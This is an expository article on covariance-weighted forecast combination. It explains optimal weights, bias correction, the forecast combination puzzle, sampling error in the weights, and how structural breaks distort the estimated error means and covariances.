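# Covariance-weighted forecast combination under structural breaks and non-stationarity

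## How covariance-weighted combination works and what it assumes

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by taking a weighted average. Economists, energy companies, retailers and epidemiologists all use it. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field's first fifty years in *Forecast combinations* and found that nearly 14% of the forecasting papers published in 2021 were about combination.

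Covariance-weighted combination sets each forecast's weight according to how large its past errors were and how closely they moved with the errors of the other forecasts. If forecasters knew the true variances and covariances of the errors, and these never changed, the resulting weights would give the lowest mean squared error of any weighted average. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the variances and covariances from limited past data, the true values may have changed since, and a simple average often does as well or better.

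### Two forecasts

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The bias of a forecast is its average error. Its mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, is the average of its squared errors, which equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias. A forecaster who predicts inflation one percentage point too low every year has an error variance of zero and an MSFE of 1.

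Now combine two forecasts, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. Because the weights sum to one, the combined error is the same weighted average of the two separate errors. Suppose for the moment that neither forecast has any bias. The combined MSFE is then

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the two error variances and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the errors, which is positive when the forecasts tend to miss on the same side. This is a parabola in w, and its lowest point lies at

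w = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂).

The formula goes back to Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*.

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 2.25, and their errors have a covariance of 0.75 (a correlation of 0.5). The optimal weight on the first forecast is (2.25 − 0.75) / (1 + 2.25 − 1.5) = 1.5/1.75 = 0.857, which leaves 0.143 for the second. The combined MSFE is 0.964. Equal weights give 1.1875, which is worse than using the first forecast alone. The optimal weights improve on the first forecast alone by less than 4%, so most of their advantage over equal weights comes from not giving half the weight to the less accurate forecast.

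### Any number of forecasts

With N forecasts, the error variances go on the diagonal of an N × N table and the covariances everywhere else. Call this covariance matrix S, and write **1** for a column of N ones. For a column of weights w, the variance of the combined error is w′Sw. The weights that minimise it, subject to summing to one, are

w = S⁻¹**1** / (**1**′S⁻¹**1**),

and the variance they achieve is 1/(**1**′S⁻¹**1**). These are the covariance weights.

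The optimal weights give every individual error the same covariance with the combined error. If one forecast's error had a higher covariance with the combined error than another's, shifting a little weight from the first to the second would reduce the variance, so the weights would not be optimal. The worked example satisfies this condition. The covariance of the first error with the combined error is 0.857 × 1 + 0.143 × 0.75, and that of the second is 0.857 × 0.75 + 0.143 × 2.25. Both equal 0.964, which is also the combined MSFE.

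The result assumes squared error loss. Wang and colleagues cite Elliott and Timmermann (2004), who showed that the best weights can change considerably when forecasting too high is worse than forecasting too low, or the reverse.

### Small and negative weights

A forecast's weight depends on both its accuracy and how strongly its errors correlate with those of the other forecasts. For example, three equally accurate forecasts might each have error variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors of the first two and 0.2 between the third's errors and those of each of the others. The covariance weights are then 0.267, 0.267 and 0.467. Because the first two forecasts nearly duplicate each other, together they receive only slightly more weight than the third.

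A weight can also be negative. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?* that, with two forecasts, the less accurate one gets a negative weight when the correlation of the errors exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. In the worked example that ratio is 1/1.5, or 0.667, and the correlation of 0.5 is below it. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the weights become 1.235 and −0.235, with an MSFE of 0.953. At exactly 0.667 the second forecast gets a weight of zero, because its error equals the first forecast's error plus unrelated noise and it therefore adds no information to the first.

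Subtracting a forecast can make a combination more accurate. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will be 20 degrees and that two forecasts are 18 and 17. Suppose also that the second forecast's error always has the same sign as the first's and is 1.5 times as large. Then three times the first minus twice the second gives 54 − 34 = 20. No average with positive weights can reach the true value when both forecasts are on the same side of it. Here, because the ratio of the errors is fixed, the gap between the forecasts shows how far the true value lies beyond the better one.

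High correlations between forecasters' errors are also normal. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, examined forecasts of US real GDP since 1980 from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters, he found only one negative correlation of errors and few correlations below 0.4, and the most common values were close to one. The errors are correlated because next quarter's shock, which no forecaster foresees, enters all of them. Elliott also found that the error variances within a pair were mostly similar. Radchenko and colleagues expect negative weights to appear when variances are similar and correlations are high.

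### Correcting bias

Forecasts with a bias need one more step. Elliott adds a constant w₀ to the combined forecast. With μ for the column of mean errors, the MSFE becomes

(w′μ − w₀)² + w′Sw.

Setting w₀ = w′μ removes the first term and leaves the earlier problem unchanged. In practice, the forecaster adds each forecast's mean error back to that forecast and then applies the covariance weights.

The order of these steps matters because an uncorrected bias distorts the weights. Suppose the second forecast in the worked example is one unit too low on average, with the variances and covariance unchanged. Correcting the bias first restores the weights of 0.857 and 0.143 and the MSFE of 0.964. Skipping the correction and choosing weights to minimise the raw average squared error gives 0.909 and 0.091, with an MSFE of 0.977. This treats a constant, removable error as noise and gives a useful forecast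 too little weight. A bias shared by all the forecasts passes in full into every combination whose weights sum to one, and only the constant term can remove it.

### Inverse-MSFE weights and regression weights

A simpler scheme ignores the covariances. Inverse-MSFE weights are proportional to one over each forecast's past MSFE, and they always lie between zero and one. They coincide with covariance weights when the forecasts have no bias and their errors are uncorrelated. When the errors are correlated the two schemes part company, as the worked example shows:

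| Weights | First forecast | Second forecast | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast alone | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1875 |
| Inverse-MSFE weights | 0.692 | 0.308 | 1.012 |
| Covariance weights | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.964 |

Inverse-MSFE weights recover most of the accuracy lost with equal weights, but the combined forecast is still slightly less accurate than the first forecast alone because the weights don't account for the correlation between the two forecasts' errors.

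Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, estimated the weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. If the regression has an intercept and the coefficients must sum to one, the coefficients are the covariance weights with the bias correction included. Without the intercept, the regression gives the raw squared-error solution above, which matches the covariance weights only if the mean errors are zero. Granger and Ramanathan preferred to keep the intercept and drop the sum-to-one rule. In their test on quarterly hog prices, this version beat the usual practice both in and out of sample.

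*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the weights do not sum to one, the combined error contains an extra term, equal to the outcome multiplied by one minus the sum of the weights. If the series is persistent, meaning that high values tend to follow high values, the combined errors generally become persistent too, even if the individual errors were not. An intercept can offset the extra term on average, but only while the series stays around the same level. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes the term and guarantees that a combination of unbiased forecasts is unbiased.

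### When equal weights are optimal

Equal weights give each forecast 1/N and require no estimation. Elliott showed that they are optimal if and only if every row of the covariance matrix S has the same sum, a condition that a large family of matrices satisfies. With two forecasts, the condition reduces to equal error variances, whatever the correlation. In the worked example, the row sums are 1.75 and 3, so equal weights are not optimal.

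With more than two forecasts, the rows of the error covariance matrix can have equal sums outside the textbook case of equal variances and equal covariances. Elliott gives four-forecast examples in which the covariances differ. The variances can differ too. Suppose three forecasts have error variances of 1, 1.1 and 1.3, and the covariance is 0.6 between the first and second, 0.4 between the first and third, and 0.3 between the second and third. Each row sums to 2, so the optimal weight on each forecast is exactly one third. The third forecast is the least accurate, but its errors covary less with those of the other two, which offsets its larger variance.

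Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, call the same condition the "Golden Criterion" and state it in terms of eigenvectors, meaning that multiplying S by the column of ones must return a multiple of that column. They write that the literature had missed this condition, which is hard to reconcile with Elliott's paper of fifteen years earlier. Their newer contribution is empirical. Using forecasts of the US equity premium (the return on stocks minus the return on Treasury bills), they found that real covariance matrices nearly meet the condition at short horizons and move away from it at longer ones.

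### What the forecaster must estimate

S and μ are unknown, so the forecaster estimates them with averages over an estimation window, the stretch of past errors used to compute the weights. A rolling window drops the oldest error each time a new one arrives, while an expanding window keeps them all.

The full calculation needs N means and N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which is five numbers for two forecasts and 65 for ten. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, combine 119 forecasts of US economic series and use 480 months of data to estimate the weights; a full covariance matrix would have 7,140 distinct entries. Inverse-MSFE weights need only N numbers. As Elliott points out, weights from estimated moments are guaranteed to minimise the MSFE only in the limit of an infinite sample, and the loss in accuracy from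 estimating them can exceed the whole gain from weighting.

Using a past window also assumes that the means, variances and covariances of the errors were constant throughout the window and will be the same when the outcome arrives. In Elliott's notation, the weights w_in come from S_in, the covariance matrix of the window, but the loss depends on S_out, the matrix that holds afterwards. With the means corrected, the expected squared error is w_in′S_out w_in. The estimate of S_in can be wrong because the window is short, and this sampling error occurs even if these quantities never change. Separately, if S_out differs from S_in, even a perfect estimate of S_in gives the wrong weights.

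### Stationarity and the ways it fails

Moments that stay the same over time are called stationary. The commonly used version of stationarity, as defined on Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* page, requires a constant mean, a constant variance and an autocovariance that does not depend on time. Autocovariance is the covariance between values of the series a fixed number of steps apart. For example, as long as a morning bus's route, timetable and traffic stay the same, the number of minutes it runs late varies from day to day around the same average and with the same scatter.

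A structural break is a lasting, usually sudden change in the process behind the data. For example, a bus company introduces a new roster, and from then on arrivals are far more erratic, though no later on average. A location shift is a structural break in the level around which a series moves, such as when the city closes a bridge and average lateness rises from three minutes to ten and stays there. Parameters, the numbers that describe the process, can also change gradually, such as when traffic gets a little heavier each month and average lateness slowly rises.

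Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling our Changing World*, use "non-stationarity" for both slow and abrupt change, and stress that different sources of it have different implications for forecasting. According to the Oxford Martin School's *All Change! The Implications of Non-stationarity for Empirical Modelling, Forecasting and Policy*, the expectation based on all of today's information is the best predictor of tomorrow in a stationary world. This is no longer guaranteed when the mean can shift.

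Covariance weights require the forecast errors to be stationary, but not the series itself. If two travel apps both account for the bridge closure immediately, lateness jumps but their errors behave as before. If only one does, the other app's mean error jumps and the old weights no longer suit the pair. The errors can also change when the bus's lateness does not, because an app may alter its method. In survey panels, the errors can also change because the membership does. Elliott notes that forecasters join the US survey, skip quarters and leave for good. Regression weights that need not sum to one require stronger assumptions, because the level of the series then enters the combined error directly.

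### The origins of the method and of the puzzle

Weighting estimates by their errors is a much older idea than forecasting as a discipline. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) traces it to Laplace, who derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818 but concluded that it was unworkable because he did not know the distribution of their errors.

The modern literature starts with Bates and Granger. They objected to keeping only the best forecast, because a discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information. It may use different variables, or assume a different relationship between the same ones. Using two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, they showed that a combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. They also tried five ways of estimating the weights, which Wang and colleagues write out in general form. Three of the five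 ignore the covariance between the errors. All five can give recent errors more weight than old ones, either by using a window of recent observations or by gradually discounting older ones. The formula assumes constant moments, but these procedures allow for moments that drift.

Paul Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger sets of forecasts in 1974 and found that weights built on estimated correlations performed poorly. Granger and Ramanathan's regressions followed ten years later and, according to Clemen, led to more elaborate econometric methods. Clemen reviewed more than 200 works and concluded that combining forecasts substantially improves accuracy and that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. His first suggestion for further research was to study why simple combinations are robust.

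Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, gave the name "forecast combination puzzle" to the repeated success of simple averages over estimated weights. They used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average did worse than a benchmark that used only past output growth. Combinations often beat that benchmark, and the most successful, such as the mean, responded least to the individual forecasts' recent performance. Stock and Watson remarked that this result was hard to explain with the theory of combination in a stationary environment. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, still described the reasons for the puzzle as poorly understood. He suggested misspecified models, instability, and estimation error when there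 are many models and a short sample as possible reasons.

Later evidence makes the puzzle harder to dismiss as an accident of older data sets. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), regression weights constrained to sum to one did slightly worse than the mean forecast of a panel of professional forecasters. Correcting for the predictable part of the errors made the regression-weighted combination more accurate than the uncorrected mean, but the mean with the same kind of correction was more accurate still.

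## Why weights are hard to estimate even when nothing changes

Even if the means, variances and covariances of the forecast errors never change, sampling error makes the estimated weights differ from the optimal ones. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to this error, based on a small simulation and a re-examination of one of Stock and Watson's empirical studies.

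### What a wrong weight costs

With two forecasts, the combined error is e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the separate errors and w is the weight on the first forecast. Write w* for the optimal weight. Moving from w* to some other w adds (w − w*)(e₁ − e₂) to the combined error. At the optimum both errors have the same covariance with the combined error, so the added term is uncorrelated with it, and the variances simply add up:

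MSFE(w) = MSFE(w*) + (w − w*)²D,

where D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂ is the variance of the difference between the two errors.

In the worked example from the previous section (error variances of 1 and 2.25, covariance 0.75), D is 1.75. Equal weights are 0.357 away from the optimal weight of 0.857, which raises the MSFE by 0.357² × 1.75 = 0.223, from the optimal 0.964 to 1.1875. A weight that is off by 0.1 raises the MSFE by 0.0175, or less than 2%.

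With N forecasts, using weights w instead of the optimal weights w* raises the error variance of the combined forecast by (w − w*)′S(w − w*), where S is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?* (Chan and Pauwels, 2015) uses a quadratic form of this kind to compare equal weights with estimated ones. Equal weights give the lower error variance whenever they are closer to w* than the estimated weights are, with distance measured by this quadratic form.

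### The price of estimation

The size of the sampling error is easiest to derive when the forecaster knows that the errors have mean zero, and the errors are normal and independent from one period to the next. Estimating the covariance weight is then the same as fitting the regression

e₂ = w(e₂ − e₁) + u

without an intercept, where u is the error of the optimal combination. Given the past differences between the errors, the variance of the estimated weight is MSFE(w*) divided by the sum of their squares. Averaged over all the windows of T errors that could have occurred, this comes to MSFE(w*)/[D(T − 2)]. The expected cost is D times this variance, so D cancels and leaves MSFE(w*)/(T − 2).

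With N forecasts the regression has N − 1 differences on its right-hand side, and the same steps show that the MSFE rises by an expected share of

(N − 1)/(T − N).

Ten years of quarterly forecasts give T = 40. Two forecasts then cost 1/38, or 2.6%, and ten forecasts cost 9/30, or 30%.

| Number of forecasts | 40 past errors | 100 past errors | 200 past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
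| 5 | 11% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 95% | 24% | 11% |

Having to estimate and remove the biases as well increases the combined forecast's expected squared error further. With 40 past errors, it rises from 2.6% to 5.3% above that of the optimal combination for two forecasts, and from 30% to 34% above it for ten.

Whether estimating the weights is worthwhile depends on how far equal weights are from the optimum. If the MSFE of equal weights exceeds the optimal one by a share g, estimated weights match equal weights at T = N + (N − 1)/g. In the worked example g is 23%, so seven past errors are enough. Suppose instead that the two forecasts are closer in quality, with error standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8. The optimal weight on the better one is 0.733, well above one half, but g is only 2.5%, so 42 past errors are needed. With ten years of quarterly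 data, estimated and equal weights would be roughly equally accurate.

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, used a simulation to show the effect of the number of forecasts. They built 20 candidate models for a process that never changed, ranked them, and combined only the best ones. In one setting, regression weights did 1.7% worse than equal weights with the top two models and 15% worse with the top sixteen. They point out that the forecasts in published comparisons have often already been screened this way. Screening also makes equal weights look better, because it removes the poor forecasts that would drag down a plain average.

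### Why the weights swing

Forecasters' errors are usually highly correlated, which makes the estimated weights unstable. Only periods in which the forecasts disagreed provide information about which of them deserves more weight, and when the correlation is high, these disagreements are small compared with the error that the forecasts share. The formula for the variance of the estimated weight divides by D, the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors, which shrinks towards zero as two equally accurate forecasts become more alike.

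In the next table, both forecasts have an error variance of 1, so the correct weight is always 0.5. The window contains 40 errors.

| Correlation of errors | D | Standard deviation of the estimated weight | Rise in MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 2.6% |

At a correlation of 0.99, estimated weights of 1.6 and −0.6 would not be unusual, even though the optimal weights are equal. Yet the expected loss is the same in every row. The difference between the two errors is the difference between the two forecasts with the sign reversed, so when D is small, the forecasts are nearly equal and the choice of weights has little effect on the combined forecast. For example, if two inflation forecasts are 2.0% and 2.1%, equal weights give 2.05%, and weights of 1.6 and −0.6 give 1.94%.

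This protection holds only while the forecasts stay close together. If they were 2.0% and 4.0%, equal weights would give a combined forecast of 3.0% and the extreme weights would give 0.8%. In a stationary world with a correlation of 0.99, the forecasts would almost never differ by that much.

Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, considered this instability an important reason why weights that account for the forecasts' accuracy and dependence do poorly in practice. They studied it using graphs and the sampling distribution of the weights, which describes how the weights vary from sample to sample. They analyzed combinations of two forecasts, then extended the analysis to larger combinations by treating each as a sequence of two-forecast combinations.

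Under the assumptions used here, the estimated weight for two forecasts follows a t distribution centred on w*, with T degrees of freedom. In the worked example, the second forecast's optimal weight is 0.143, but about one in nine windows of 40 past errors would produce a negative estimate. A negative estimate is therefore weak evidence that the optimal weight is negative.

### Treating the weights as random

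The usual derivation finds the best fixed weights and leaves estimation for later. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) argue in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this separation is a mistake, and that the theory should treat the weights as random from the start. *Combining Forecasts: Operational Adjustments to Theoretically Optimal Rules* (1990) showed that, for two forecasts, the best rule in practice differs from the theoretical one when the variances and covariances are estimates.

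When the weights are random, a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased. With two forecasts, this happens if the weight on the first is correlated with the gap between them. For example, if the first forecast tends to get more weight when it is above the second, the combined forecast will be too high on average. Such a correlation can arise because the forecasts and the weights often come from the same data. Adding an intercept to the combination can correct the bias.

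Second, the variance changes. If the weights are independent of the forecasts, the combined variance equals its value at the average weight plus the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap. This extra term is the increase from sampling error derived above, and it raises the whole curve of combined variance against average weight. Equal weights have no variance, so they stay on the original curve and can lie below the lowest point of the raised one. If the joint distribution of the weights and forecasts is skewed, further terms change the curve's shape, and w* may no longer be the best average weight.

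Claeskens and colleagues also measured these terms in a simulation with a million runs per setting. They generated 31 observations of a stationary series in which each value depends on the previous two, then made two forecasts of the last observation. One forecast used the 30th observation and the other used the 29th. Both used the true parameters, so only the weights needed estimating.

The bias was negligible in every setting. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the error variance was 3–4% higher with covariance weights than with equal weights. The simple formula gives 3.8% for the 28 past errors available, which is close even though the errors were not fully independent. When one forecast was much better than the other, covariance weights reduced the variance by up to about 15%. The skewness term was mostly small, but for the series with the strongest dependence over time it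 was slightly larger than the term for the variance of the weight. Nearly all the loss of accuracy in this experiment came from the variance of the weights, although the theoretical point about bias is correct.

### Leaving out the covariances

Smith and Wallis support the common advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights, which leads to inverse-MSFE weights. They base this on their simulation and a large-sample approximation to the variance of the weight.

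For two equally accurate forecasts with normal errors whose correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the inverse-MSFE weight is approximately (1 − ρ) times that of the covariance weight. The extra forecast error variance from estimating the weight is then approximately (1 − ρ)² times as large, or one hundredth as large at a correlation of 0.9. The inverse-MSFE weight is more stable because a bad quarter raises both past MSFEs by similar amounts, so their ratio barely changes. In one of Claeskens and colleagues' settings, where the correlation was 0.73, the variance term fell from 0.0381 with covariances to 0.0028 without them, almost exactly the reduction given by this approximation.

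However, inverse-MSFE weights converge to the wrong values when the errors are correlated and the forecasts differ in accuracy. In the worked example, this raises the MSFE by 5% even with unlimited data, and covariance weights do better once there are roughly twenty past errors to estimate them from.

Claeskens and colleagues show that, with two forecasts, ignoring the covariance can raise the MSFE to at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the optimal one, or 1.33 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 times at 0.9. High correlation makes dropping the covariances more attractive but also increases the potential loss. The loss approaches this limit only when one forecast is far less accurate than the other, and it is zero when they are equally accurate. Smith and Wallis's advice therefore suits panels of similarly accurate forecasters better than a mixture of good and bad models.

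### How much there is to gain

If optimal weights were far better than equal ones, a loss of a few per cent from sampling error would not matter. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, ask how large the gain from optimal weights can be under realistic conditions. They split each forecast error into an unforeseeable shock shared by all the forecasts and a part specific to that forecast.

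When the weights sum to one, the common shock appears in full in the combined forecast's error. It does not change which weights are optimal or the absolute amount by which they reduce MSFE relative to equal weights. But it raises the total MSFE, so the reduction is a smaller share of the total. The shock also adds noise to the regression that estimates the weights, so a larger shock variance increases the MSFE added by sampling error in the weights.

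The worked example fits this description if the common shock has a variance of 0.75 and the individual parts are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.25 and 1.5. Suppose the quantity becomes harder to predict and the variance of the common shock rises to 7.5. The optimal weights are still 0.857 and 0.143, and they still reduce the MSFE by 0.223, but that reduction falls from 23% of the optimal MSFE to 2.9%. The forecaster now needs 37 past errors to break even instead of seven.

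Elliott and Liao then drew correlation matrices for the individual parts at random, requiring equal variances, positive correlations and nonnegative optimal weights. In the vast majority of draws, equal weights were less than 5% worse than optimal weights. With seven forecasts and 100 past errors, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the expected loss from sampling error, and with 200 past errors, 90% still were. In a simulation with seven forecasts, 100 past errors and a variance of 1 for both the common and individual parts, the average MSFE was 1.404 with the true optimal weights, 1.427 with equal weights and 1.495 with estimated weights.

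The third requirement, that weights can't be negative, makes a large difference. When Elliott and Liao allowed negative optimal weights, the corresponding figures were 1.313, 1.469 and 1.398, so estimated weights performed clearly better. Radchenko and colleagues expect negative weights in panels of similar, highly correlated forecasters, so the gains are small partly because of a restriction that the survey evidence doesn't clearly support.

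Even with non-negative weights, equal weights can do worse than estimated ones. The worst case for equal weights is when some forecasts have uncorrelated individual errors and the rest are near copies of one another. The optimal combination averages the first group and drops the copies. With two forecasts in the first group and six copies, the MSFE was 1.735 with equal weights and 1.614 with estimated weights. Elliott and Liao consider such sets unlikely, since a forecaster would probably notice six nearly identical forecasts and ignore most of them.

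Having many forecasts usually reduces the possible gain further. Suppose the individual parts of 50 forecasts each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with only their two neighbours in the list. A plain average reduces the variance of the individual part to 0.036, so optimal weights can lower the MSFE by at most another 0.036. By the formula above, estimating those weights from 100 past errors would nearly double the MSFE.

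### Noise in the comparison itself

An MSFE measured over a limited number of forecasts is also an estimate. Chan and Pauwels simulated a stationary series and compared equal weights on two poor models with a forecast from the true process. With only five evaluation periods, equal weights had the lower measured MSFE more than 40% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in less than 4% of cases. Equal weights could also appear to beat the true optimal weights, which involve no estimation. These misleading results became rarer as the evaluation period grew.

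Differences this small are hard to detect. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, optimal weights beat equal weights by 2.5%. A forecaster would need about 640 outcomes, or 160 years of quarterly data, for the average difference in squared errors to reach twice its standard error. Smith and Wallis concluded that the advantage of equal weights in the study they re-examined had "no practical significance". In some reported cases of the puzzle, the two methods may be equally accurate and equal weights may have done better by chance, although chance alone would not favour equal weights repeatedly.

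### Matching the best forecast or beating them all

The accuracy lost to sampling error in the weights also depends on the forecaster's goal. Yang (2000), in *Combining forecasting procedures*, derived limits on how much accuracy combining can gain or lose, and warned that indiscriminate combining can make forecasts much worse because the best weights are so hard to estimate. Qian and colleagues build on Yang's distinction between two goals. "Combining for adaptation" aims to do as well as the best single forecast, without knowing in advance which forecast that is. "Combining for improvement" aims to do as well as the best weighted combination, which may be better than every forecast in the set.

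The best combination can never be worse than the best single forecast, since putting all the weight on one forecast is itself a combination. But it is harder to find. Picking out one of N forecasts takes much less information than pinning down N separate weights. With N forecasts and T periods, Qian and colleagues report that the cost of adaptation grows in proportion to

log(N)/T,

while the cost of improvement, for T greater than N², grows in proportion to

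N log(1 + T/N)/T.

For shorter records the second rate becomes log(N)/√(T log T). These are minimax rates, which give the smallest added error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. With ten forecasts and 400 periods, the first rate is 0.006 and the second, in its form for longer records, is 0.093. Both leave out unknown constants, so they can't be read as percentages of the MSFE, but they show why including more forecasts adds little error for the first goal and much more for the second.

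Covariance weights and regression weights are used for improvement. For adaptation, Qian and colleagues use Yang's AFTER algorithm, which ignores covariances and raises a forecast's weight exponentially as its past squared errors fall below those of the other forecasts. They compared the methods in two simple settings. In each, they fitted the models to 60 observations, combined the models' forecasts of 40 more, and scored the last 20 combined forecasts.

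In the first setting, one forecast used the only variable that drove the outcome and the other was the historical average. No combination could improve on the first forecast in the long run, and AFTER did best. Regression weights did worse than AFTER throughout, and worse than equal weights when the outcome was hard to predict. In the second setting, two variables drove the outcome and each forecast used one of them. AFTER did worse than equal weights because matching the better forecast discarded the information in the other. Regression weights did best when the variables had a strong effect, but did worse than equal weights when the effect was weak.

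However, the success of regression weights in the second setting is little evidence of how well covariance weights perform. Each forecast captured half of the predictable movement, so the best combination was their sum, with a weight of one on each. Among weights that sum to one, equal weights were already optimal.

In *Combining Forecasts for Universally Optimal Performance*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues repeated the first comparison with a forecast that contained all the information in its rival. Regression weights again did poorly at every signal strength. Forecasters seldom know beforehand which situation applies, and part of the puzzle may come from using an ambitious method when combining could not improve on the better forecast.

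### What constraints do

Restricting the weights limits how far sampling error can move them. Zou and colleagues give the most complete theory so far. They split the MSFE into unavoidable noise, squared bias and variance, and compare regression weights under different restrictions. If some fixed set of weights would recover the mean of the outcome exactly, tighter restrictions generally increase the bias, because they may exclude that set. Tighter restrictions also reduce the variance, which is highest for an unrestricted regression with an intercept, lower without the intercept, and lower again when the weights must also sum to one.

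Requiring the weights to sum to one does not by itself bound the variance, because a huge positive weight can offset a huge negative one. If every weight must lie between zero and one, the variance can't exceed N times the sum of the squared forecasts. Adding the sum-to-one rule removes the factor N. These bounds are very loose, and even the tighter one is about 800 squared degrees for two temperature forecasts near 20 degrees. They rank the rules by their worst case and are a poor guide to typical losses. Covariance weights have no finite bound, yet their expected loss with two forecasts and 40 well-behaved errors is 2.6%.

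Zou and colleagues also explain that forbidding negative weights gives the same result as computing ordinary covariance weights from a matrix with some of its entries reduced, which makes the rule a form of shrinkage. In the worked example with the correlation raised to 0.8, the covariance is 1.2 and the optimal weights are 1.235 and −0.235. Forbidding negative weights changes them to 1 and 0. Ordinary covariance weights would also be 1 and 0 if the covariance were 1.0 and the second variance were 1.85 instead of 2.25.

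This helps if the high covariance was an accident of the sample, but if it was real, the rule forgoes a gain in accuracy. In this example, the rule raises the MSFE from 0.953 to 1, or by about 5%, whereas estimating the weight from 40 past errors would raise it by 2.6%.

### What sampling error cannot explain

Under stationarity, equal weights can't beat the true optimal weights on average. Their expected advantage over estimated covariance weights therefore can't exceed the accuracy lost by estimating the weights, and it equals that loss only if equal weights are optimal. With ten forecasts and 40 past errors, the advantage can be as large as 30%, enough to explain much of the disappointment with estimated weights. With two forecasts and 100 past errors, the limit is 1%, or 2% if the forecaster also estimates the biases.

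Dependence between the errors can raise these figures. Forecasts made every quarter for a year ahead have overlapping errors, because one shock affects four of them in a row. If each shock affects all four equally, the loss from estimating the weight is about 2.75 times as large, but still less than 3% for two forecasts and 100 past errors. Elliott and Liao likewise accept that, for many covariance matrices and long enough samples, estimation error cannot be the reason averaging wins. If equal weights repeatedly beat a two-forecast combination by 5% or 10% despite a long window, the more likely explanation is that the errors in the window no longer represent future errors.

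## What a structural break does to estimated means, covariances and weights

After a structural break, the estimation window contains errors from two regimes, but the next outcome comes from only one of them. Wang and colleagues recommend the simple average in such cases, because structural change tends to hurt sophisticated methods more. This advice suits breaks that make the covariance weights far worse than equal weights, but some breaks leave the covariance weights exactly right. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below assume a window long enough to make sampling error negligible.

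### What the window measures

Suppose a fraction a of the window predates the break. The errors have means μ₀ and covariance matrix S₀ before the break, and μ₁ and S₁ after it. The means therefore shift by d = μ₁ − μ₀.

The average error in the window is aμ₀ + (1 − a)μ₁, which lies between the old and new means. The old errors scatter around a point that is (1 − a)d below this average, and the new ones around a point that is ad above it. The distance between the two centres adds to the measured spread, and the window therefore estimates

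aS₀ + (1 − a)S₁ + a(1 − a)dd′.

The matrix dd′ has the squared shifts on its diagonal and the products of each pair of shifts off the diagonal. This third term appears even if the variances and covariances do not change, and it is largest when the break lies in the middle of the window.

For example, two travel apps might predict a bus's lateness with uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1. After a bridge closes, both apps underestimate the lateness by four minutes on average. If half the estimation window falls after the closure, the third term adds 0.25 × 16 = 4 to both variances and to the covariance. The estimated variances are then 5 and the estimated correlation is 0.8, even though the errors are uncorrelated within each period.

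The estimated means are out of date too. A forecaster who corrects each forecast by its average error in the window removes only a share 1 − a of the shift, so a bias of ad remains. With weights w, the MSFE after the break is

w′S₁w + a²(w′d)².

### Common shifts

A common shift moves all the mean errors by the same amount c, as in the example of the two apps. The third term then adds a(1 − a)c² to every entry of the covariance matrix. Adding a number k to every entry raises w′Sw by k for any weights that sum to one, so a common shift leaves the covariance weights unchanged. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, proves the same result for the common shock in the previous section.

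The uncorrected part of the shift still raises the MSFE, but by the same amount for covariance weights and equal weights. A break that multiplies every variance and covariance by the same factor also leaves the covariance weights unchanged.

Inverse-MSFE weights lack this protection. In the worked example from the earlier sections (error variances of 1 and 2.25, covariance 0.75), suppose that both forecasts become 2 units too low and that half the window falls after the break. Without bias correction, the past MSFEs rise by 2, to 3 and 4.25, and the weight on the first forecast falls from 0.692 to 0.586. This moves the weight further from the optimum of 0.857 and raises the variance of the combined error from 1.012 to 1.093. The larger the common shift, the closer the weights come to one half, which would do no harm if the true optimum were near one half.

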